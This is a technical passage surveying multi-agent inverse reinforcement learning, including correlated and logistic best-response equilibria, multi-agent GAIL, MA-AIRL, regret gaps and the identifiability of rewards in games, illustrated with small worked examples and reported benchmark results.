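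The most realistic test covers six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years. Each quarter, each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, which makes 729 joint actions. Compared with a baseline using only the frequency of each joint action, the logistic model reduced log loss by 2.6%, single-agent maximum-entropy IRL by 4.3% and the regret method by 6.3%. The three predicted equally well whether any chain would act, but differed in predicting which one, where one would expect rivalry to matter. The gains are small, partly because no chain acted in over 80% of the observations.

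### Correlated equilibria over time

Waugh and colleagues' method treats each decision as a separate one-shot game. For Markov games, Ziebart and colleagues instead select the correlated equilibrium whose joint actions have the highest causal entropy. They assume that the rewards are known, so their method predicts behaviour but does not yet infer rewards. In the game of Chicken, it gives each outcome a probability of one quarter.

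The solution has a recursive form like that of soft value iteration:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( E(s, a) − Σ_f c_f G_f(s, a) ).

E(s, a) is the expected entropy of all later play after joint action a. G_f(s, a) is the expected return the deviating player would gain from deviation f, and c_f is a multiplier that is positive only where the no-regret constraint binds. Rewards enter only through G_f. Optimising over whole sequences of actions would require exponentially many variables in the number of steps, but working backwards from the last step leaves one small convex problem for each state and time step.

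The no-regret condition here is the weaker of two in use. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In the weaker kind, players receive recommendations only as they reach each situation. In the stronger kind, each player receives a complete policy at the start. This is a stronger requirement because a player who knows the complete policy in advance has more ways to profit by deviating from it.

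Ziebart and colleagues generated 100 random games for each number of players and tested how well seven kinds of correlated equilibrium predicted one another. One was the maximum-entropy equilibrium, and the other six each favoured some goal, such as the highest total reward or the lowest reward for one player. With three players and eight joint actions, the maximum-entropy equilibrium had an average log loss of 1.97 bits, against 2.52 to 2.83 for the others. With four players, its loss was 3.48 bits, and all the others did worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 4 bits. The others' losses are understated because they exclude events to which a method gave zero probability, up to 18% of cases on average. The behaviour to be predicted was always another exact equilibrium, so the test confirms the worst-case guarantee but doesn't show how well the method predicts people.

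### Repeated noisy replies

To infer rewards by maximum likelihood, an observer needs the probability of each joint action as a function of the rewards. Yu and colleagues point out that the existing concepts define behaviour only indirectly, as the solution to a set of constraints. They propose the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), which they define by a procedure. For a one-shot game it runs as follows:

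1. Start from any joint action.
2. Take the players in turn. Player i looks at the others' current actions and draws a new action with probability proportional to exp(λ rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).
3. Repeat indefinitely. The long-run distribution of the joint action is the LSBRE.

Here players respond to the others' current actions, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they respond to the average of what the others might do. With λ = 1, if Ben is at exit A, Ana earns 1 from A and 0 from B, so she picks A with probability e/(e + 1) = 73.1%. If Ben is at B, she picks B with the same probability. Ben responds to her in the same way, so after every move they are at the same exit with probability 73.1%.

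| | Both at A | Both at B | Ana at A, Ben at B | Ana at B, Ben at A | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| LSBRE | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 73.1% |

Under both concepts Ana picks each exit half the time, and so does Ben. They differ only in that LSBRE correlates the two choices, so an observer who knows where Ben is also knows where Ana probably is. A quantal response equilibrium can also produce a 73% meeting rate, at λ ≈ 2.44, but only if both favour the same exit and each pick it 84% of the time.

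The right model depends on how the players reach their decisions. LSBRE suits people who can see and adjust to one another before their choices take effect, such as two pedestrians working out who steps aside. If Ana and Ben choose only once, at the same moment and without any shared cue, nothing could produce the correlation.

### When the replies fit together

The procedure specifies how each player's action depends on the others'. These rules are compatible if a single joint distribution has all of them as its conditional probabilities. They are compatible when all players share one reward r, because the distribution proportional to exp(λ r(a)) has the required conditionals. For Ana and Ben, the weights are e, e, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages in the table. When the reward is shared, the procedure is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a joint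 distribution by updating one variable at a time.

The players' rewards need not be identical, as long as a single function F(a) changes by the same amount as a player's reward whenever that player alone switches actions. Chicken has such a function, equal to 1 when exactly one driver swerves and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, the drivers therefore crash 13.4% of the time under LSBRE, compared with 25% in the quantal response equilibrium.

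The players' rules are no longer compatible when their interests are opposed. Suppose Ben wants to avoid Ana and earns 1 when they are at different exits. If they take turns moving, the probability that they are together is 73% just after Ana moves and 27% just after Ben moves. If a random player moves each time, they are together half the time and Ana's exit is independent of Ben's, even though her rule is to choose his exit with probability 73%.

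Yu and colleagues cite research showing that the long-run distribution nearly reproduces such incompatible rules when they have been learned from a large enough dataset. But rules learned from one dataset describe one joint distribution, so they are nearly compatible from the start. Rules derived from opposed rewards may not be even nearly compatible, as Ana and Ben's case shows, so the approximation is least reliable in competitive games.

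For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues run the procedure at the last step, where only immediate rewards matter, and work backwards. At each earlier step, the action value Qᵢ(s, a) replaces the reward. It equals rᵢ(s, a) plus the expected value of continuing, which includes the entropy of player i's own later choices. With a single agent, there are no other players to respond to, and the result is the maximum-causal-entropy policy. With several agents, each player's policy given the others' actions solves the same entropy-regularised problem, which lets the adversarial method MA-AIRL fit a reward to each demonstrator.

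## Adversarial learning from several demonstrators

MA-AIRL builds on multi-agent GAIL, which Song, Ren and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018). Both methods train one policy per demonstrator and get the rewards from classifiers, but multi-agent GAIL is based on Nash equilibrium, while MA-AIRL is based on LSBRE.

The simplest way to imitate several demonstrators is to run GAIL once for each, with cloned policies standing in for the others. Each learner then adapts to clones that are not used afterwards. Song and colleagues instead train all the learners together.

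### From Nash equilibrium to one classifier per agent

Single-agent IRL seeks a reward under which the demonstrator does better than any alternative policy. Song and colleagues used the definition of a Nash equilibrium to derive a version of this comparison for games. Let D be the demonstrators' policies and D₋ᵢ be all of them except agent i's.

1. Give each agent i a value vᵢ(s) for each state. Let qᵢ(s, aᵢ) be the return it expects from action aᵢ if the others keep to their policies and later states are worth vᵢ. In a Nash equilibrium, vᵢ(s) ≥ qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for every state and action, and the agent's own policy achieves vᵢ(s) on average.
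2. Move these inequalities into the objective, each with a Lagrange multiplier, and extend them from single steps to long trajectories.
3. Set each multiplier to the probability of its trajectory when agent i follows an alternative policy πᵢ and the others behave like the demonstrators. As the trajectories get longer, the terms add up to Σᵢ [ Jᵢ(πᵢ, D₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(D) ], where Jᵢ is agent i's expected return. This is the total that the agents would gain if each switched policy alone.
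4. Choose rewards that keep even the largest such total small, subject to a penalty ψ on the rewards and with a bonus for causal entropy. With one agent, this is the problem that Ho and Ermon started from.

As in the single-agent case, IRL followed by planning then amounts to matching occupancy measures. But the theorem assumes that the learned rewards have only one equilibrium, and even the exit game has three. It also assumes that each learner acts alongside the real demonstrators, whose policies the observer doesn't have. The practical algorithm therefore has the learners act alongside one another and compares their behavior with the recordings. Song and colleagues prove that this substitution leaves the solution unchanged if the entropy bonus is zero, so multi-agent GAIL doesn't use entropy even though it derives from maximum-entropy IRL.

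Each agent has its own discriminator Dᵢ(s, aᵢ), which learns to distinguish the agent's actions from its demonstrator's and provides the agent's reward. The discriminators influence one another only through the environment.

Training a separate discriminator for each demonstrator can fail to capture coordination between them. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose one of two exits and meet on 80% of trips, half of these at each exit. On the other trips, each of them is equally likely to be the one at exit A. Each discriminator receives only one person's choices, which are exit A half the time. Two learners who choose between the exits independently and with equal probability match both records perfectly but meet on only 50% of trips. Separate discriminators are enough if the demonstrators choose independently in each state, as Nash equilibrium requires, or if later states reveal whether they met.

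### Shared, separate and opposed rewards

Song and colleagues offer three versions of the method for different kinds of game. The centralised version assumes that all agents share one reward, so a single discriminator can evaluate their joint action and would detect the missed meetings. The decentralised version uses the separate discriminators and makes no assumption about how the rewards are related.

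The third version is for two players with opposite rewards. If the demonstrators are in equilibrium, a demonstrator earns at least as much against an imitator as against the other demonstrator, and an imitator who replaces a demonstrator earns at most as much as that demonstrator did. The discriminator therefore learns to give player 1 high rewards when a demonstrator plays that role against an imitator, and low rewards when an imitator plays it against a demonstrator. The demonstrators are not available to play these matches, so the method pairs their recorded trajectories with the imitators' trajectories.

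The main tests used simple simulated agents that move on a plane, with 100 to 400 demonstration episodes of 50 steps. In one cooperative task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal but can't move, and must guide a listener there. Centralised multi-agent GAIL performed as well as the demonstrators with 200 episodes, while behavioural cloning performed much worse than them even with 400.

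Song and colleagues tested prey trained by each method in a chase against pursuers trained by behavioural cloning. The prey scored −85.0 with the decentralised version, −89.4 with the zero-sum version, −91.4 with the centralised version and −93.2 with behavioural cloning. The centralised version did worst of the three, as expected, because it is designed for agents with the same goal.

In another test, two-legged walkers had to carry a long plank over bumpy ground after learning from ten demonstrations on flat ground with a heavier load. Walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed on 39.8% of attempts, compared with 26.2% for those trained by centralised multi-agent GAIL. The GAIL walkers could practise on the bumpy ground, which cloning does not allow.

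### Replacing the joint likelihood

Like GAIL, multi-agent GAIL does not recover a reward, because its discriminators' outputs approach 1/2. Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL to recover one. They assume that the demonstrators follow an LSBRE with λ = 1 and try to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded joint actions, which is the sum of log π(a | s) over all time steps.

This likelihood is intractable because π(a | s) is the long-run distribution produced by repeated noisy replies and generally has no formula. For seven drivers with four routes each, π(a | s) is a table of 16,384 probabilities for every state, and each change to the rewards changes the whole table.

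Each single reply does have a formula. In a one-shot game,

log πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) = rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − log Σ exp(rᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's own alternatives a′ᵢ, only four in the case of the drivers. Yu and colleagues replace the joint probability with the product of these conditional probabilities over all agents. Statisticians call this product a pseudolikelihood, after work by Besag in 1975. In a game with several steps, Qᵢ takes the place of rᵢ.

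The product is not a probability distribution. If Ana and Ben each earn 1 for meeting, it assigns 0.731² = 0.53 to each of the two ways of meeting and 0.07 to each way of missing, which adds up to 1.21. But maximising it can still give the right reward. Let w be the unknown reward for meeting and m the share of trips on which they meet. Ana's part of the pseudolikelihood has the derivative

m − exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1),

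which is zero at w = log(m / (1 − m)). If the true reward is 1, m approaches 73.1% as trips accumulate, and w approaches 1.

The general proof works the same way. With unlimited data, agent i's part of the gradient is

E[ Σ ( p(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) − πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ; θᵢ) ) ∇rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over aᵢ, the average is over the others' actions, and p is the demonstrators' actual distribution. At the true parameters, the two probabilities agree and the gradient is zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that, as the number of demonstrations grows, some point with zero gradient approaches the parameters that maximise the joint likelihood. A neural network may have other such points, and training could end at one of them.

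The proof also assumes that the conditional probabilities of the long-run distribution equal the reply rules that produced it. This is true when the replies are compatible, for example when all players share a reward. It fails when the players' interests conflict, as in the earlier example where Ana wants to meet Ben and he wants to avoid her.

If a randomly chosen player moves each time, Ana and Ben meet half the time, so the estimate of Ana's reward for meeting is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 instead of the true value, 1. If they take turns and the observer records only the positions just after Ben's moves, the meeting rate is 27% and the estimate is −1, which would mean that Ana wants to avoid Ben. More data would make the observer more confident in the wrong sign.

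### One structured discriminator per agent

To maximise the pseudolikelihood, MA-AIRL gives every agent a discriminator of the single-agent AIRL form:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + πᵢ(aᵢ | s)), with fᵢ = gᵢ + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ estimates agent i's reward and hᵢ accounts for reward shaping. The policies are initialized by cloning the demonstrators, and training then repeats the single-agent AIRL loop with all the policies running together. In each iteration, each agent's gᵢ and hᵢ are trained to distinguish its demonstrator's transitions from those its policy generates, and the policy is then trained on either the usual AIRL reward or gᵢ alone.

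During training, the network that estimates an agent's future rewards also takes the other agents' actions as input, which makes learning less noisy. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations.

That restriction creates a mismatch with the theory because the reply πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s) depends on the other agents' actions, while the trained policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) does not. Suppose Ana and Ben are LSBRE demonstrators who each earn 1 for meeting, and a discriminator takes both their exits as input. If both learners choose their exits by coin toss, the best discriminator for Ana has exp(f) = 0.366/0.5 = 0.731 for each way of meeting and 0.134/0.5 = 0.269 for each way of missing. The difference in f is exactly 1, the true reward for meeting.

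But Ana's learner has no information about which exit Ben's learner is choosing, so both exits give it the same average reward and it keeps choosing each one half the time. The learners meet on 50% of trips, compared with 73% for the demonstrators. Training has recovered the correct reward, but more training won't bring the learners' behaviour any closer to the demonstrators'. In the algorithm as printed, the discriminator receives only the agent's own action and the states before and after it, so it can't recover even the reward unless the next state shows where the other player went.

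Yu and colleagues also assume that the LSBRE is unique. This is always true for a finite game with a fixed order of moves, because any joint action can eventually follow any other. Their assumption that demonstrators follow an LSBRE is much less certain. The demonstrators in the tests were policies trained on the true reward. Each chose its actions from its own observation, so their choices lacked the correlation that the theory predicts.

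The partition function used in the derivation is a further problem. For each agent, it treats the other agents' choices as part of a random environment, just as the 2008 path model treats chance. In principle, it therefore gives too much weight to trajectories on which the others happened to help.

### What the tests found

Yu and colleagues used 200 demonstration episodes of 50 steps each. In the navigation task, three agents had to cover three landmarks, and the communication task involved the speaker and listener. The table shows average returns and their spread across training runs.

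| | Navigation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Random policies | −391.3 ± 10.1 | −125.8 ± 3.5 |
| Multi-agent GAIL | −52.8 ± 3.0 | −12.81 ± 1.60 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 ± 2.5 | −12.73 ± 1.56 |
| Demonstrators | −43.2 ± 2.7 | −12.71 ± 1.61 |

In navigation, multi-agent GAIL covered 97% of the distance from random play to the demonstrators, and MA-AIRL closed about half of the remaining gap. In communication, the difference between the methods is far smaller than the spread, so it is not evidence that either is better.

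In the competitive task, one agent tried to reach a target while an adversary tried to keep it away. Against the demonstrators' adversary, the agent scored −6.79 with MA-AIRL and −6.98 with multi-agent GAIL, a difference again within the spread of about 0.3. MA-AIRL's adversary held the demonstrators' agent to −7.37, better than multi-agent GAIL's adversary (−6.92) and even the demonstrators' own (−6.80).

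For IRL, it matters more whether the learned rewards resemble the true ones. In the competitive task, the correlation between learned and true returns averaged 0.694 for MA-AIRL and 0.445 for multi-agent GAIL. In navigation, MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high, while multi-agent GAIL's started high and fell sharply during training, as expected when the discriminators' outputs approach 1/2.

Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, could not reproduce the reported correlations, though they acknowledge that differences between the implementations may explain this. They also found that a reward with a low correlation can still lead to expert behaviour. Shaping alone can produce such a reward.

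Jeon and colleagues therefore tested the rewards differently, by discarding the trained policies and training new ones on the finished rewards. On the small tasks, MA-AIRL with separate discriminators was among the best methods by this measure. This is better evidence that the rewards are usable than a correlation is, but it does not show that they transfer, because the new policies were trained in the same environment.

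### More agents

In the original MA-AIRL, every agent has its own value network, or critic, and each critic reads the observations and actions of all agents. Doubling the number of agents doubles both the number of critics and the input to each. Jeon and colleagues replaced these with a critic whose attention mechanism all agents share. For agent i, it computes a weighted sum of information about the others,

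Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, with weights Pᵢⱼ that sum to one over j ≠ i,

where vⱼ summarises agent j's observation and action. The network learns which agents deserve large weights. A driver's critic could then concentrate on the two nearest cars and almost ignore the rest. The method, MA-DAAC, also reuses old experience to train both the policies and the discriminators.

Jeon and colleagues tested MA-DAAC with 8, 12 and 16 agents. Half were rovers that could move, and the others were towers that were each given one rover's destination and had to send that rover messages. MA-DAAC learned much faster than the earlier methods, and its speed depended little on the number of agents. With 16 agents and 50 demonstrations, its improvement over multi-agent GAIL was 41.2 on the paper's scale, compared with 6.5 for MA-AIRL. With 8 agents and 200 demonstrations, the advantage disappeared, with an improvement of 0.04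 for MA-DAAC and 1.6 for MA-AIRL. The quality of the learned rewards, measured by retraining, still declined as the number of agents grew.

Separate discriminators worked far better than centralised ones in these large tasks, because each has fewer inputs but the same amount of data to learn from. But they conflict with the state-only rewards that help single-agent AIRL transfer to new environments. A speaker observes only the goal's colour, which never changes during an episode, and its message appears only in the listener's next observation, so a separate discriminator that ignores actions can't distinguish helpful messages from useless ones. A centralised discriminator can, but it scales badly. Jeon and colleagues leave open how to learn rewards that are both scalable and robust.

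Later work has varied the same two methods. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists versions that add attention mechanisms to multi-agent GAIL's policies, share parameters among agents for use in biology, or adapt AIRL to distributed settings. *Spatiotemporal Attention-Augmented Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (2025) notes that most multi-agent IRL still assumes similar agents that can see everything, and that stable reward inference is an open problem when all agents keep changing.

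### Agents who differ in hidden ways

Demonstrators in the same role may want different things. Suppose half of all drivers at a junction value going first at +2 and the other half at −2. With λ = 1, the two groups go first 88% and 12% of the time, so a single reward fitted to everyone would show no preference. A latent variable can account for such differences by representing an unobserved trait, such as a driver's impatience, which the method infers from behaviour along with the reward. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (2020) adds such variables to MA-AIRL. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) applies a related idea to driving data, where the hidden trait is each person's level of intelligence in the game.

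Latent variables make rewards more ambiguous. A driver who often gives way may value courtesy or expect others to be aggressive, and a short recording can fit both explanations.

### A method without discriminators

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, extend IQ-Learn to several agents. For each one, they learn an action value that already averages over what the others might do:

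Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ].

The policy is proportional to exp(λQ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)). This removes the mismatch in MA-AIRL, because the policies in both the theory and the program depend only on the state. Haynam and colleagues attribute this condition to Yu and colleagues, but it is the rule for a quantal response equilibrium, not an LSBRE.

With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary decision process, so IQ-Learn's objective applies to it. The method then fits a reward for joint actions so that its average over the other agents' choices equals the reward that Q̄ᵢ implies. Many rewards meet this condition. If Ana and Ben each choose an exit by tossing a coin, a reward of 1 for meeting averages 0.5 at either exit, and so does a reward of 0.5 for every outcome.

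The experiments covered gem collecting on a grid, a cooking game and a four-car junction. Haynam and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods in average reward, sample efficiency and reward recovery, often by factors of more than two to five. Ratios of average reward are hard to interpret at the junction, where a car earns 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision, because totals can be close to zero or negative.

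### Equal returns, unequal temptations

Suppose Ana is in a slow lane next to Ben. She earns 1 if she waits her turn. If she cuts in front of him, she earns 3 if he brakes and 0 if he closes the gap. The demonstrator in Ben's role would close the gap, so Ana always waits, and no recording shows how Ben responds when someone cuts in. An imitator of Ben that would brake for her therefore still matches every recording. As long as Ana waits, everyone earns what the demonstrators earned, but she could now earn 2 more by cutting in.

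*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with two measures. The value gap is the most that any agent's return falls short of the demonstrators' when everyone follows the learned policies. The regret gap compares the most any agent could gain by deviating from the learned policies with the most it could gain by deviating from the demonstrators' policies. In the example, the value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 2.

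They split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

1. The difference between deviating among the imitators and deviating among the demonstrators: 3 − 0 = 3.
2. The gain from deviating among the demonstrators: 0 − 1 = −1.
3. The ordinary shortfall in return when nobody deviates: 0.

Matching behaviour in the recorded states controls only the third part. The first depends on what the demonstrators would have done in states they never visited, so no number of recordings of the same behaviour can determine it. Tang and colleagues construct a game of H steps in which the imitators match the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly, yet one agent can still gain H − 2 by deviating. The imitators are therefore not in equilibrium, even though the players share a reward and would both benefit from the deviation.

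For a single agent, the two gaps are equal. The distinction also matters little when the other agents follow their learned policies, as in a traffic simulation, but it matters when people can respond strategically to the imitators, for example by learning that an automated car always brakes.

Tang and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which need information about the unvisited states:

- **MALICE** assumes that the demonstrators visit every state with at least some probability β. It gives more weight to errors in states that a deviating agent would reach often.
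- **BLADES** lets each agent deviate in simulation and asks the demonstrators what they would do in the states that result.

Let ε be the remaining imitation error, as each method measures it, and let u be a limit on how much harm one wrong step can do. Both methods bound the regret gap by a term of order εuH. Under the same coverage assumption, ordinary cloning and IRL guarantee only εuH/β, where 1/β is at least the number of states. IRL loses its usual advantage over cloning on long tasks here because practising in the environment does not reveal how the demonstrators would have responded to a deviation.

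The remedies are not yet practical because both algorithms go through every deviation they guard against. With 10 states and 3 actions, one agent has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, ways of remapping its recommended actions. Tang and colleagues leave workable approximations to future research. The remedies also produce policies, not rewards, and Liao and colleagues treat the recovery of rewards in games as a separate problem. A correct reward for Ben would be useful for predicting how he responds when Ana cuts in.

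### When imitation error does limit exploitation

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) ask in *Matching Multiple Experts* when a small imitation error guarantees that the learned policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. If the demonstrators are in equilibrium and visit every state, exactly matching how often they take each joint action in each state reproduces their policies everywhere, so the learned policies are also in equilibrium. Matching only how often they visit each state does not guarantee this, even if they visit every state, because different actions can produce the same visits but very different rewards.

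Bergerault and colleagues prove that when matching is approximate, computing the smallest possible incentive to deviate for a given matching error is PPAD-hard, even for a fully known one-shot game between two players.

They do obtain a usable bound when each demonstrator's policy is the best reply to anything the others might do. If ε is the average error in the cloned action probabilities and n the number of agents, nobody can gain more than

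2nε / (1 − γ)²

by deviating. With two agents, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4, where the largest conceivable gain is 20. With γ = 0.99 it is 400, which is above the largest conceivable gain of 200 and therefore says nothing.

For other games, the bound has an extra term for how far an agent's best reply can shift when the others' policies change slightly. In the exit game, Ana's best reply jumps from B to A as Ben's probability of choosing A passes 50%. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that entropy regularisation can smooth such jumps. If Ana replies softly with λ = 1, a change in Ben's probability from 49% to 51% moves her own probability only from 49.5% to 50.5%.

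Noisy choice also helps with coverage, because a softly rational demonstrator has some chance of taking any action, so unlimited recordings would eventually include every state the agents can reach. But the important states may be extremely rare. If cutting in led to a crash worth −20 to Ana, she would try it about once in 1.3 billion trips at λ = 1, and the recordings would almost certainly contain no example of Ben's response.

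## What can be recovered from interacting agents

Even a complete record of how everyone behaves in every state would not determine what each person wants. Suppose Ben picks exit A on 80% of trips and Ana picks it on 73%, and they choose independently. If they are in a quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, the log odds of Ana's choice equal the average advantage of A over B. Let x be that advantage to her when Ben is at A, and y the advantage when he is at B. The observations then supply one equation:

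0.8x + 0.2y = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

Many pairs of x and y satisfy it, and some of them have opposite meanings.

| What Ana wants | x | y | Ana at A, if Ben is there 80% of the time | Ana at A, if Ben is there 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A, wherever Ben is | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| To meet Ben | 1.5 | −1 | 73% | 38% |
| To avoid Ben | −0.5 | 7 | 73% | 99.6% |

All three rewards fit the record perfectly, but they lead to very different predictions once Ben changes his habits.

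The number of reward values to recover grows quickly with the number of agents. With seven drivers and four routes, one driver's reward table has 16,384 entries, but that driver's choice probabilities supply only three equations. By contrast, a single soft agent's behaviour determines its reward except for one number per state, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.

### Feasible rewards in a Markov game

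In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) describe the feasible reward set, which contains every combination of rewards, one per agent, under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. If each agent always takes the same action in a given state, the only requirement is that no agent gains by switching alone, so the set does not limit what an agent would earn if another agent switched.

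They illustrate this with a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. Each earns 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares, and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees them always hunt the stag learns only that neither would do better by hunting a hare while the other hunts the stag. One feasible reward makes the stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hares disappears. Another creates new equilibria in which one hunter pursues the stag alone.

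Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only the rewards that preserve all the equilibria of the original game. But the observer sees just one of these equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general.

Noisy choice gives the observer more to work with, as it does for a single agent. Suppose the hunters have rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1, and hunt the stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let u be the gain from switching to a hare when the other hunts the stag, and v the gain from the same switch when the other hunts a hare. Then

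0.89u + 0.11v = log(0.22/0.78)/0.5 = −2.53,

0.78u + 0.22v = log(0.11/0.89) = −2.09.

The solution, u ≈ −3 and v ≈ 1, matches the true values and rules out both distorted games. The absolute level of the rewards stays unknown. The example also depends on two convenient assumptions, that the hunters share one reward table and that the observer knows how rational each of them is. If the hunters were equally rational and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical and u and v would again be ambiguous.

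Freihaut and Ramponi also say that entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, but the exit game with λ above 2 is a counterexample. The lack of uniqueness does not undermine the inference of rewards, because the equations hold at each equilibrium, but it matters when someone uses the inferred rewards to predict new behaviour.

For a Markov game with two agents, the corresponding equation for agent 1 is

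Σ π₂(b | s) r₁(s, a, b) = (1/λ) log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ Σ π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) V₁(s′),

where the first sum runs over agent 2's actions b and the second over b and the next state s′. The right-hand side is Cao and colleagues' single-agent formula, with agent 2 treated as part of the environment. The single-agent results therefore apply to the average on the left, but not to the separate entries r₁(s, a, b). Even if the observer somehow knew all the other entries, solving for the last one would mean dividing by π₂(b | s). If agent 2 takes action b 1% of the time, an error of 0.01 in the average becomes an error of 1 in that entry.

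Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples that is enough to estimate the feasible set, assuming that the observer can try any joint action in any state. They measure accuracy by the most that any agent could gain by deviating from the recovered policies under the true reward. To keep this below ε when each agent always takes the same action in a given state, the number of samples is of order

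γ² R² S K / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward, S the number of states and K the number of joint actions. For a noisy equilibrium between two agents, the bound also has a factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action. If Δ falls from 10% to 1%, the bound rises 10,000-fold. And however many samples the observer collects, they only make the estimated set more accurate. They do not single out the true reward within it.

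### Simpler rewards and new companions

One way to get further is to restrict the form of the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that are separable, which means that each agent's action contributes its own term:

r(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b).

In a one-shot game, Ben's term g is the same whatever Ana does, so it cancels when she compares her actions, and her log odds determine f up to a constant. If the game is also zero-sum, Ben's reward is −f − g, and his log odds determine g in the same way. Both players' log odds together determine the whole reward table up to a constant. With several states, some ambiguity from reward shaping can remain because the state values are unknown.

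Separability is a strong assumption. Only the first of the three rewards in Ana's table is separable, because under the other two her preference between the exits depends on Ben. In a one-shot game, the assumption rules out any wish to meet or avoid someone, and such wishes are often what the observer wants to find out about.

Another way is to observe the same agent with different companions. Suppose Ana sometimes travels with Cem, who picks exit A on 20% of trips, and she picks it on 38% of their trips together. If she feels the same about both companions, this adds the equation 0.2x + 0.8y = −0.5, and the two equations together give x = 1.5 and y = −1, so she wants to meet them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) develops a related idea for Markov games, where a new group changes how an agent's actions affect the next state. Two groups can be enough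 to recover each agent's own reward up to a constant if the groups' dynamics differ sufficiently. Some ambiguity can remain when agents also care about one another's rewards.

### Zero-sum games

When two players have exactly opposed interests, both players' choices are evidence about a single table of payoffs. Liao and colleagues use this to recover rewards from a quantal response equilibrium with a known λ. Let Q(a, b) be player 1's payoff, which is also player 2's loss. Comparing each action with the player's first action gives

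Σ π₂(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = (1/λ) log(π₁(a)/π₁(1)), summed over b,

Σ π₁(a) [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −(1/λ) log(π₂(b)/π₂(1)), summed over a.

Once the observer has estimated the choice probabilities, these equations are linear in the payoffs. If the two agents have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations, far fewer than the mn entries of the payoff table. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that Q(a, b) = θ·φ(a, b), where φ(a, b) is a vector of d known features.

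For example, suppose Ana is now a ticket inspector and Ben has no ticket. She gains θ_A if she catches him at exit A and θ_B at exit B, and he loses the same amount. With λ = 1, she stands at A 52.2% of the time and he leaves by A 36.2% of the time. The equations are

0.362θ_A − 0.638θ_B = log(0.522/0.478) = 0.088,

0.522θ_A − 0.478θ_B = −log(0.362/0.638) = 0.567,

and the solution is θ_A = 2 and θ_B = 1. Ben avoids the exit where the fine is higher, and the size of his preference helps to reveal the fine.

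The solution is unique exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank d, which requires that there be at most m + n − 2 unknown weights. Whether the condition holds also depends on how the players behave. If the fines were equal, both players would use each exit half the time, and both equations would reduce to θ_A = θ_B. Raising both fines from 1 to 100 would then have no effect on the data.

When the rank condition holds, the observer estimates the choice probabilities by counting and finds θ by least squares. When it fails, Liao and colleagues keep a confidence set, which contains every θ of limited length that satisfies the estimated equations to within a tolerance. The tolerance shrinks as the number of observed rounds N grows, and the set closes in on the true set of feasible weights. The distance between the two sets is at most of order

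√( (m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound, while doubling both players' actions roughly doubles it.

In a Markov game, action values replace payoffs. Liao and colleagues solve the equations for the action values at each time step, estimate the transition probabilities from the same recordings, and subtract the discounted average value of the next state to get the reward. The reward at one step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and at every later one. Estimating the policies by counting actions also requires enough visits to every state. Another version fits a parametric model of the policies by maximum likelihood, which pools data across states but guarantees accuracy only on average.

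Tests of the one-shot method used simulated players and between 1,000 and 1,000,000 observed rounds. When one player had four actions, the other had six, and two weights were unknown, the errors in the estimated weights and payoffs shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. When each player had six actions and the equations did not fully determine the six weights, the estimates did not converge to the true weights, but the predicted behaviour still converged to the true equilibrium.

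The Markov game in their tests had four states, five actions per player and six time steps.

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in equilibrium policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
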